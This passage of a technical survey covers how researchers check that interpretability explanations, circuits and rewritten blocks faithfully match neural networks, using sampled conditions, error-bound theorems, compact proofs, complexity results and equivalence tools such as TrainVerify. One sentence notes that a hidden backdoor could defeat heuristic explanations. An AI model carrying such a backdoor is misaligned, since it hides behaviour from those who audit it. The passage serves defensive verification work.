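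They check the conditions by sampling, so their findings are measurements rather than proofs. The failure rates they report are upper bounds at 95% confidence.

### Testing the conditions on a logic solver

For their main case study, Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-block transformer to decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes every clause true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₂", over at most five variables. The model classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

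In the researchers' explanation, the first block reads the clauses. Neurons in the second block then test the formula against the 32 possible assignments of true and false, and the output layer outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is on. Only 34 neurons matter, and the researchers wrote two versions of the rules for them. In the simple version, a neuron switches on if any assignment from a certain set satisfies the formula. In the other, each neuron has a small decision tree that also allows some assignments to keep it off.

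| Step | Condition | Failure rate, simple rules | Failure rate, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the clauses | prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Reading the clauses | prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Testing assignments | prefix equivalence | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Testing assignments | prefix replaceability | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Final answer | prefix equivalence | 0.3% | 1.3% |

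The simple rules predict the model's answers better and its neurons much worse. Someone who compared only the answers would choose these rules, even though they are more often wrong about what happens inside the model. Agreement on answers is weak evidence of how the model works, because the model is 99.76% accurate and any correct solver would agree with it on almost every formula, whatever method the solver used.

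Even the decision trees get at least one of the 34 neurons wrong on up to 18% of formulas, though requiring all 34 to be right is a strict test. The replaceability results depend on a favourable choice of concretization. Abstraction counts a neuron as on when its activation exceeds 0.5, but when the researchers put "on" neurons back into the model, they gave them an activation of 2. Without this boost, the failure rates rose to 13.5% for the simple rules and 24.9% for the decision trees. The real model sometimes adds up moderate activations from several neurons, which a rule like "any neuron is on" doesn't capture.

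To show what the component conditions miss, Palumbo and colleagues replaced each clause from the explanation's first step with a random one 1% of the time, which corrupted nearly a tenth of the lists. The component conditions for the later steps didn't change, because those steps still received the model's real activations, but the prefix failure rate for the final answer rose from 1.3% to about 3.2%.

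A component can also be wrong without changing the final answer. Adding up the component failure rates of the undamaged explanation gives an upper bound of about 19% on the failure rate of the final answer, but the measured rate is 1.3%. A wrong neuron often makes no difference because another active neuron already determines the answer. Component checks alone would therefore have made the explanation look much less reliable than it is.

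Palumbo and colleagues' other case study is a network that adds two numbers modulo 113, meaning it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues explained the network as a calculation with sines and cosines. They supported each step separately but did not test how errors build up. Palumbo and colleagues found that every condition held on their test set. However, the conditions require exact equality, so they first had to decide which continuous values to treat as equal. For the middle step, they counted two values as equal if they led to the same answers in both the model and the program. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the step failed on every input. The perfect score therefore shows that the middle step has the right effect on the answer, but not that the model's internal values closely match the explanation.

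The conditions leave other gaps. An analyst could make the program look simple by moving part of the computation into the translations. Palumbo and colleagues suggest allowing only simple translations, such as linear ones. A network with two routes to the same answer is harder to handle, because replacing one route with a wrong explanation changes nothing while the other still works. Somani's model has this kind of backup, since it closed 98% of quotations correctly without its selected heads. A stricter condition would require the explanation to hold when parts are replaced in every combination, but Palumbo and colleagues know of no efficient way to test this.

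They also outline how to test the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small but do not run the test. The published explanation doesn't specify how the model combines information from several heads that do the same job, so there is no complete program to check.

### A theorem for adding up errors

When the parts pass on continuous values, small errors can be present at every step, and their effect depends on how much later parts enlarge them. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For f in the example above, it is 6.

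Suppose that a model F consists of blocks numbered 0 to n − 1, and F̂ uses a replacement for each. Andric proves in the *BlockCert* preprint that if block i and its replacement never differ by more than εᵢ on the same input, and both have a Lipschitz constant of at most Lᵢ, then

‖F̂(x) − F(x)‖ ≤ Σᵢ εᵢ · Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ · … · Lₙ₋₁

Each block's error is multiplied by the constants of all the blocks after it. The proof follows the error through one block at a time:

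error after block i ≤ Lᵢ · (error before block i) + εᵢ

The first term is the existing error, scaled by the replacement block. The second is the new error that the replacement adds. In the two-block example, the first block contributes an error of 0.05 and the second multiplies it by at most 6, so the difference is at most 0.3. At x = 1, it equals 0.3.

The constants matter far more than the individual errors. Take 12 blocks with an error of 0.01 each:

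| Lipschitz constant of every block | Limit on the total error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 2.57 |
| 2 | 40.95 |

When each block doubles distances, the first block's error alone can grow to 0.01 × 2¹¹ = 20.48, half of the total. An engineer who wants a tight limit should therefore spend the most effort on the early blocks.

Andric states the theorem for error bounds that hold at every possible input to a block, but the proof uses εᵢ only at the activations that the original model actually produces. The Lipschitz constant accounts for the gap between those activations and the slightly wrong ones that the replacement receives. Checking each block on the original model's activations is therefore enough, provided that somebody has also proved the Lipschitz constants. Andric wrote the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. This verifies the formula,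 but not the error bounds and Lipschitz constants that people put into it.

### What BlockCert measured

Andric's extracted blocks copy the original weights, so any differences come from how the original software and the interpreter carry out the same arithmetic. The experiments therefore test the interpreter, not how well the theorem handles a pruned or simplified block.

Each block's certificate records measurements, not a proof. It also lists hashes of the weights, so anyone can check that they have the same files and repeat the measurements.

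Besides GPT-2 small, Andric tested TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 blocks, and three blocks of Llama-3.2-3B. The harder TinyLlama test used ten prompts with 251 tokens in total. To pass, a block had to reproduce the original output to within a small threshold, such as 0.01, on at least 94% of tokens. Block 15 had the lowest score, about 94.5%. A model assembled from saved copies of all 22 blocks had a perplexity within 0.00006 of the original's, as expected from identical weights.

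The theorem requires the largest error of each block, but the figures Andric lists as worst cases appear to be averages. For block 5, the listed figure is 0.0066, yet about 5% of that block's tokens missed the threshold. If the threshold was 0.01, the block's worst error must have been above 0.01. The listed figure also matches the block's mean error on the default prompts. A limit calculated from averages isn't valid even for the prompts Andric ran.

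A bigger problem is that the Lipschitz constants make the limit on the whole model's error far too high. For five TinyLlama blocks, Andric combined limits for the attention and MLP parts and got constants from about 160,000 to 600,000. If every later block had a constant of 160,000, the limit would allow the first block's listed error of 0.002 to grow to more than 10¹⁰⁶. The largest difference observed anywhere inside the model was 2.13, and Andric acknowledges that the limit is many orders of magnitude too high. The MLP limits also hold only within a small region, so they wouldn't support a claim about all inputs.

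Actual stretching seems to be much milder. In another experiment, Andric scaled down the MLP in block 15 to make TinyLlama refuse more harmful requests, and refusals rose from 0 to 3 out of 12. The edit changed the block's output by up to 4.26 and the final internal vector by up to 42.23. That is a factor of about 10 over six blocks, or roughly 1.5 per block. A proof can't use this factor, because a different prompt or a different change might produce a larger one.

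The theorem is unnecessary for the prompts that Andric ran, because running both models shows the final difference directly. It would be useful for prompts that nobody has run, but no one has proved a bound on the blocks' errors on those prompts.

### Using an explanation to prove something about the original

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (NeurIPS 2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues prove claims about the whole original model, using an explanation of its parts to shorten the proof. They don't prove that a replacement matches the original.

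Their networks are one-layer transformers with a single attention head and no MLP. Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. This task has a complete specification, so the proofs compare the network with the right answers and give a lower bound on its accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences. The researchers trained 151 such networks from different random starting points and applied 102 proof strategies to each. The networks' true accuracy averaged 99.92%.

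The networks all work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so most of the attention goes to the largest number in the sequence. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. The direct path from the last number to the output has little effect.

| Proof | Average accuracy proved | Estimated operations |
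|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Cheapest treatment of attention and the direct path | 28.3% | 2²¹ |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence and needs no explanation of how the network works. It is the same kind of exhaustive check that Somani ran on a list of prompts.

The cubic proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. Consider the sequence 5, 20, 63, 40. If the network is right on simpler sequences such as 5, 5, 63, 40 and 20, 20, 63, 40, which keep the same largest and last numbers, it must also be right on the mixed one. The proof therefore checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. It needs about four million times less computation than brute force, but the accuracy it guarantees is lower by less than five percentage points, because it counts a sequence as wrong whenever any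 of its simpler versions fails. The reduction in computation grows with sequence length. For sequences of ten numbers, brute force would take 64¹⁰ runs, about 10¹⁸.

Sub-cubic proofs save more computation by finding the worst case for each part of the network separately. They assume that anything the explanation omits takes the value that reduces the model's performance most, an approach Gross and colleagues call *pessimal ablation*. The result is a proof because it covers every value the omitted parts could take, whereas ordinary patching uses one chosen set of values.

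The worst cases of different parts can require incompatible inputs. Suppose one part contributes 10y and another −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z lies between −1 and 1. Their sum is z, so it is never below −1. But the first part is lowest at y = 0, where it is 0, and the second is lowest at y = 1, where it can reach −11. Adding these minimums gives −11, which no input can produce. Someone who knows that the second part depends mostly on y can move the −10y into the first part before looking for the worst cases. The first part is then always 0 and the second is at least −1, which gives the correct lower bound of −1. Without this trick, the sub-cubic proof establishes an accuracy of 35% instead of 70%.

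Understanding a component helps with a proof about the whole model by showing which details the proof can ignore without losing much. Gross and colleagues found that strategies based on more detailed explanations generally gave shorter proofs. They also found what they call suggestive evidence that, among proofs of similar length, the proven bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the explanation's fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the result.

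A short proof may not be enlightening, and they concede that theirs produced no new insights into these networks. They also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying, even though the idea is easy to state. The shortest proofs save little computation at this size. The one in the last row of the table takes about as many operations as the ordinary sub-cubic proof and proves much less.

Later work applied the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to compare rival explanations of networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as permutations. Its own explanation gave tighter limits on accuracy, with shorter proofs, than earlier explanations did, and the limits were close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of the networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024)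 explained the MLP in modular addition networks, which earlier explanations had left as a black box, and supported its explanation with a formal proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general test for explanations of how a network works, whatever method produced them.

### Structureless noise

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is the part of a network that has no apparent pattern. In the networks that Gross and colleagues studied, one pattern in the table of attention scores is about 600 times as strong as the next, so ignoring the others makes almost no difference.

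Computing the full table requires multiplying several large matrices, which a shorter proof has to avoid. The researchers tried simplifying each matrix and bounding the remainder. Each remainder was small and looked like random noise, but their worst-case combination gave an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the resulting bound on accuracy was trivial.

A simple sum shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a calculation leaves out 10,000 terms, each either 0.001 or −0.001. Their total is typically about 0.1 in magnitude if their signs are random, but 10 if they all have the same sign. A proof has to allow for 10 unless it can show that the terms partly cancel, which may require adding them all up, the very work the proof was meant to avoid. *BlockCert*'s enormous limits have a similar cause, because the theorem assumes that every block amplifies the error as much as possible.

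Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why small errors don't accumulate. If so, understanding every important mechanism in a large model still wouldn't produce a short proof about the whole model.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, concludes that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks because a proof has to account for every interaction between parts, including accidental ones. Its alternative, a *heuristic explanation*, would treat the leftover terms in the example above as random, like the digits of π, and estimate their total at around 0.1 instead of 10.

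The Center also produced a heuristic explanation for the networks that pick the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved limits did. But they aren't lower limits, so the true accuracy could be lower than estimated.

To judge such explanations, the Alignment Research Center proposes *surprise accounting*. It adds the number of bits needed to state an explanation to the number of bits of surprise that remain once one knows it. The Center's example is a circuit of logic gates that has eight inputs and always outputs "true":

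- With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given either answer, so the total is 256 bits.
- The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit and leaves 106.25 bits of surprise, for a total of 107.25.
- One half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other half, so one of them is always true. Stating this takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

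The last explanation is also a proof. The OR-gate explanation isn't, but it still counts as partial understanding. The two parts of the total correspond to the length of a compact proof and the looseness of its bound, but the parts share a unit, so we can add them.

If somebody has hidden a backdoor in a network, assuming that the unexplained parts are unrelated gives the wrong answer. The Center expects that it would have to build the explanation while the network trains to catch such cases.

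In 2025 the Center adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's outputs from its weights more accurately than random sampling can with the same amount of computation (*Competing with sampling*). *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, presents the underlying conjecture that an algorithm using a network's structure can estimate anything at least as well as sampling can.

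Such a method could help check components by detecting disagreements too rare for random tests to find. But it would only estimate how often the component and the original disagree, and it couldn't establish that they agree on every input.

So far the results cover only untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that passes an approximate probability distribution through a network instead of running the network on specific inputs. For wide MLPs with random weights, the method was more efficient than sampling in theory and in experiments. Random weights are the most favourable case for a method that assumes no structure by default, and the Alignment Research Center is still working on extending it to trained networks. The center has also opened a contest to improve the estimates for random networks, with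 at least $100,000 in prizes, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

Even tiny trained networks are much harder. *AlgZoo*, the Center's collection of small trained models, includes one with 432 parameters. For that model and most of the other larger ones, the Center would consider just matching random sampling "a major research breakthrough".

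## What limits verification on large networks

Each unstable ReLU unit can double the number of cases a verifier has to consider. Complexity theory suggests that no verifier can avoid this growth on every network.

### The hardest cases

Finding an input on which two ReLU networks differ by more than δ is NP-complete. In the VeryDiff paper, Teuber and colleagues prove that finding an input that two networks classify differently is also NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for either problem, because it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Proving that there is no disagreement is coNP-complete, so such proofs probably can't always be kept short.

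A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logical formula with m clauses, such as "a or b" and "not a or not b", and let each variable be a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Give each clause a score, here min(1, a + b) and min(1, (1 − a) + (1 − b)). ReLU units can compute these scores because min(1, z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − z). If S is the sum of the scores, define the network

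N = ReLU(S − (m − 1) − m·Σ min(v, 1 − v))

where the last sum runs over the variables v and penalizes values between 0 and 1. At a = 1 and b = 0, both clauses are true and N = 2 − 1 − 0 = 1. If no choice of true and false satisfies a formula, its network outputs 0 everywhere. A component that always outputs 0 therefore agrees with N to within 0.5 exactly when the formula can't be satisfied. Anyone who could quickly decide agreement for all networks could also quickly solve every such formula.

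Trained networks may be much easier to verify than networks built from hard formulas. If only ten units are unstable in a region, there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of phases, however many other units the networks have. The complexity class also doesn't predict which checks will be harder in practice. Differential reasoning helps with numerical agreement but not with Top-1 equivalence, although both are in the same class.

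### Searching for circuits

Finding the smallest circuit would be hard even if checking each one were instant. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed this kind of search for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks made only of layers of ordinary neurons, in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. In one version of the problem, the task is to find a circuit within a given size limit that matches the network's output on a single given input. Checking a candidate takes one run, but there are very many candidates, and the problem is NP-complete.

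Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that researchers believe to be harder than NP. Even checking one candidate can be hard, because it requires showing that no input makes the circuit and the network disagree. If the circuit only has to match on a single input, researchers can efficiently translate the problem into a logical formula and give it to a standard satisfiability solver, which often works well. They can't expect to do the same when the circuit has to match on every input.

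Adolfi and colleagues also tested whether restricting the problem makes it easier. It stays hard for shallow networks with few inputs and outputs, and even for very small circuits. For example, there are about 6 × 10²⁰ ways to choose five neurons from the 36,864 MLP neurons in GPT-2 small. The hardness for small circuits suggests that no algorithm has a running time that is exponential only in the size of the circuit. Approximation doesn't help much either. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it.

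Some weaker problems can be solved quickly, such as finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit for a single input. This circuit contains at least one component whose removal breaks agreement with the original model, but the rest may be unnecessary. It is not yet known whether there is a fast way to find a subset-minimal circuit of any size, from which no group of components can be removed without breaking agreement.

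A restriction also helps with backup routes, like the one Somani found in a GPT-2-scale model. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network keeps its output on one input no matter which components from a chosen set they remove. The computation required grows exponentially only with the size of the set. Two attention heads have four combinations, counting the one that removes neither, and 20 heads have about a million. All 144 heads in GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³.

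Adolfi and colleagues think these results help explain why circuit searches have had mixed success. A popular algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 tests components one at a time and removes those whose removal has little effect. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This explanation is plausible, but worst-case theory can't confirm it, because trained networks might have structure that makes good circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Some of the disagreement between studies also arises because researchers use different ablation methods.

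The proofs cover MLPs, not complete transformers. Adolfi and colleagues note that transformers contain MLPs, so the results are relevant to searches for individual neurons in them. The hardness results should also apply to any method meant to work on all transformers, since these include transformers in which the MLPs do all the computation. The upper limits on difficulty don't automatically apply to transformers, because they may rely on properties of MLPs that softmax attention and LayerNorm lack.

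### What researchers have checked so far

The table gives one result from each of the main studies of components and explanations. If a study covers several networks, its row describes only one.

| Study | Model | Component | Domain | Time or work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues | image classifier with 72 filters | circuits averaging 19 filters | small regions around three images | 50 minutes per circuit | proof |
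| Teuber and colleagues (VeryDiff) | particle-jet classifiers with 40–160 units | pruned copies | large regions of 16 inputs | up to 10 minutes per query | 77 proofs and 1,427 counterexamples from 1,600 queries |
| Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (NNEquiv) | nine pairs of small ReLU networks | one network of each pair | 900 regions around known disagreements | 2.7 seconds per success | 890 counterexamples |
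| Somani | modified GPT-2-scale model, about 124 million parameters | circuit with three connections | 1,280 prompts | 67 seconds | proof |
| Gross and colleagues | one-layer transformer with one attention head | whole model, compared with the right answers | all 16.8 million inputs | about 2²⁵ operations | proof of a minimum accuracy |
| Anani and colleagues | ResNet-101 | choice of the circuit's parts | one edit to a set of 50 images | 1,000 runs of the search | guarantee of stability at 99.9% confidence, not of agreement |
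| Palumbo and colleagues | two-block transformer | program that explains the model | randomly drawn formulas | runs on a sample | measurement |
| uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso | GPT-2 small, about 124 million parameters | IOI circuit | a million pairs made from 1,000 prompts | a million comparisons | measurement |
| Andric | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 22 blocks rewritten with the same weights | ten prompts | runs on 251 tokens | measurement |

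A model's size can be a misleading guide to what a proof covers. Somani's proof covers only three connections and doesn't involve most of the model's 124 million parameters. Hadad and colleagues' classifier is far smaller, but their verifier compared each circuit with the entire network over infinitely many inputs. The largest networks in VeryDiff's evaluation had 3,072 units. None of these studies proved that a circuit agrees with a full language model over a continuous region, and the only result for a model with more than a billion parameters is a measurement rather than a proof.

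### What a search of GPT-2 small would cost

GPT-2 small has 12 blocks with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total. Suppose a researcher used Hadad and colleagues' single-pass search, which tries removing each component once, with their limit of 45 seconds per query. If every query took the full 45 seconds, the search would take

36,864 × 45 seconds ≈ 19 days

A 19-day search is acceptable for an important model, but the verifier probably couldn't resolve the queries. At the start of the search, the joint network contains two nearly complete copies of GPT-2 small. For a ten-token prompt, the verifier would have to evaluate 737,280 MLP neurons, 120 times as many as in a pair of VeryDiff's largest networks, as well as the attention and normalization steps. If every query timed out, the search would remove nothing and return the whole model after 19 days.

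Other searches would change the number of queries but not make each one much easier:

| Search | Queries | Time at the limit | What it finds, if every query is decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search over neurons | about 16 | 12 minutes | a quasi-minimal circuit |
| One pass over 144 heads and 12 MLP layers | 156 | 2 hours | a coarse circuit of whole heads and layers |
| One pass over neurons | 36,864 | 19 days | a circuit that may still contain removable neurons |
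| Repeated passes over neurons, worst case | about 680 million | 970 years | a locally minimal circuit |

The binary search is fast because it tests large groups of neurons together, but the circuit it finds could contain thousands of unnecessary neurons. The search over heads and layers is also fast, but when a circuit includes a whole MLP layer, the search doesn't identify which of that layer's 3,072 neurons matter.

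More computers would help some searches more than others. The hitting-set method, which gives a lower bound on circuit size, uses independent queries, which can run in parallel. Spending 30 seconds on each pair of neurons would take about 650 years on one machine but about eight months on a thousand. A pass that removes neurons one by one is harder to split across machines because each query depends on which neurons it has already removed.

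A researcher could avoid continuous regions by running every possible prompt. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion (50,257²) two-token inputs. Checking them all at the overall rate of Somani's exact checks (1,280 prompts in 67 seconds) would take about four years. Hardware that ran 10,000 inputs per second in ordinary arithmetic would take three days, but the same hardware would take 400 years to run all three-token inputs, and GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens. Enumeration is therefore practical only when the researcher restricts the prompts, for example to one template with a few possible words in each gap.

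### What the verification competition covers

The annual competition for neural network verifiers shows more broadly what tools attempt. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 25 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, when, according to Ladner and colleagues, 11 teams entered 13 tools on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 queries.

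Several of the 2026 benchmarks include large networks:

| Benchmark | Parameters in each network | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, image classification | 138 million | about 150,000 |
| cGAN, image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| TLL Verify Bench, lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| ViT, image classification with transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |

These figures describe the questions the organizers set, and a tool scores nothing for a question it can't answer. They also show why the number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. VGGNet16 has more parameters than GPT-2 small. The cGAN networks, some of which include vision transformers, can be very large, but only five inputs vary. A verifier can split each input's range in half to get 32 smaller problems, whereas doing the same with 3,072 inputs would give 2³⁰⁷² problems.

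The ViT benchmark is limited evidence about language models because its networks classify images rather than process text and have about 1,600 times fewer parameters than GPT-2 small. The time limit for its 200 queries averaged about 100 seconds.

Most competition queries concern a single network. The older version of the format used for these queries couldn't express properties involving several networks, so anyone comparing two had to join them first, as Hadad and colleagues did. The format's developers removed this restriction in a version released in 2026. The team behind PyRAT, which came third, adapted its tool to such properties by using zonotopes that track relations between the networks. This should make it easier to include component checks in future competitions, but not to carry them out.

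Some teams accept weaker guarantees so they can handle larger networks. The NNV team, whose tool came fifth, added a method based on *conformal prediction*, which uses sampled outputs to calculate a range likely to contain new ones. They report that it works better on larger networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox searches for inputs that produce extreme outputs and can report that a property holds if none of the outputs it finds violate that property. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound, because the search may miss a worse input.

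Rounding also complicates the results. After the 2025 competition, VNN-COMP's organizers reported that some inputs were counterexamples on one machine but not on another. For 2026, they required every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted region. If the network's output missed the condition for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001 when the organizers ran it, the tool that submitted the input still got full points, but the organizers didn't use the result to penalize a tool that claimed a proof. A similar rule would suit component checks when a difference exceeds the tolerance by less than the rounding error.

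### Models with hundreds of billions of parameters

One kind of agreement check already works on some of the largest language models. Training such a model requires engineers to divide its calculations among thousands of processors. A mistake in the division can silently change what the model computes, and ordinary tests may miss it because dividing the work also changes the order of operations and therefore the rounding. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, found 79 bugs of this type in the records of three training systems. Their tool checks that the divided calculation, called the *execution plan*, is mathematically equal to the model's original single-device definition:

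g(x) = f(x) for every input x

Here f is the original definition and g is the execution plan. There is no tolerance, and the claim covers a whole training step, including the calculation of weight updates.

| Model | Parameters | Processors in the plan | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3 | 405 billion | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
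| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 billion | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 236 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

The proofs ran on one machine with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory. Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs in plans for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and TrainVerify detected each within a minute. TrainVerify also found new errors in nnScaler, the training system they used. In one, a plan split a text among processors but did not split the position information to match, so each processor processed its piece as if it were the start of a text.

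### Why this check scales

The execution plan uses the same weights as the original definition, and the verifier doesn't need their values. Suppose one output of a layer is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. A plan might compute x₁w₁ on one processor and x₂w₂ on another, then add the results. The verifier can use algebra to prove that the two formulas are equal for all inputs and weights. If the plan leaves out the addition, the first processor returns only x₁w₁. Setting all four values to 1 gives a counterexample, with an output of 1 instead of 2.

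TrainVerify first simplifies the two expressions and checks whether they match. It calls a solver only if this quick test fails. Bound propagation had trouble with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) because it approximated each copy separately. An algebraic comparison avoids this problem because the two identical terms cancel to 0.

TrainVerify also divides the model into stages. nnScaler records how each piece of data in the plan corresponds to data in the original, for example that two processors hold the two halves of a list. TrainVerify uses these records to find points where the two calculations should match. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs match and proves that the outputs do too. The next stage can then rely on that result. Because each stage of the plan is exactly equal to the original, no error can grow from one stage to the next, unlike in Andric's theorem about approximate replacements.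 TrainVerify can check many stages at once and accepts the plan only if all of them pass.

TrainVerify also saves work by exploiting the repetition within each stage. Every entry in the product of two matrices follows the same formula, whatever the matrices' size, so TrainVerify checks smaller matrices. It keeps at least two terms in sums like the one above, because a missing addition wouldn't show up in a sum with only one term. Lu and colleagues prove that equality for the small matrices implies equality for the full ones. In their tests, increasing the length of the model's internal vectors from 1,024 to 16,384 barely changed the verification time. Adding layers or processors increased it, and in the largest plans the solver's work could grow at least quadratically with the number of ways the plan divided the calculation.

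These methods depend on the two functions being equal. In DeepSeek-V3, each token passes through a few specialized subnetworks. To reduce communication, the distributed version may limit which ones a token can use, which changes the calculation slightly. TrainVerify lets the user replace this approximate step with the exact one before the proof, so the proof doesn't cover the approximation's effect. A pruned copy or a circuit consists largely of such approximations.

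TrainVerify also doesn't check for rounding errors or verify the low-level code that runs on each processor. It treats the original model definition as correct, so an error there would carry over into the execution plan.

*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes three other tools, Aerify, Entangle and Scalify, which use rules of algebra to find equivalent forms of two calculations and check whether they are the same. The paper's own method compares versions of a model written for different software frameworks. It looks for new rules during verification because a fixed list may not cover every way programmers write the same calculation.

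Some component checks could use the same approach. Andric's rewritten TinyLlama blocks have the original weights, so an algebraic comparison might prove that they equal the original blocks in exact arithmetic for every prompt, instead of measuring the difference on ten prompts. Somani's guarantee about the GPT-2-scale model with its program heads switched off works in a similar way, because training left the rest of the model unchanged. If a circuit leaves out neurons with nonzero effects, algebra can cancel only the terms it shares with the original model. In the running example, ReLU(x) cancels and 5·ReLU(x − 0.9) remains. To bound the remaining difference, the verifier needs the actual weights and the domain, and in a large model it may have to follow that difference through every later layer.
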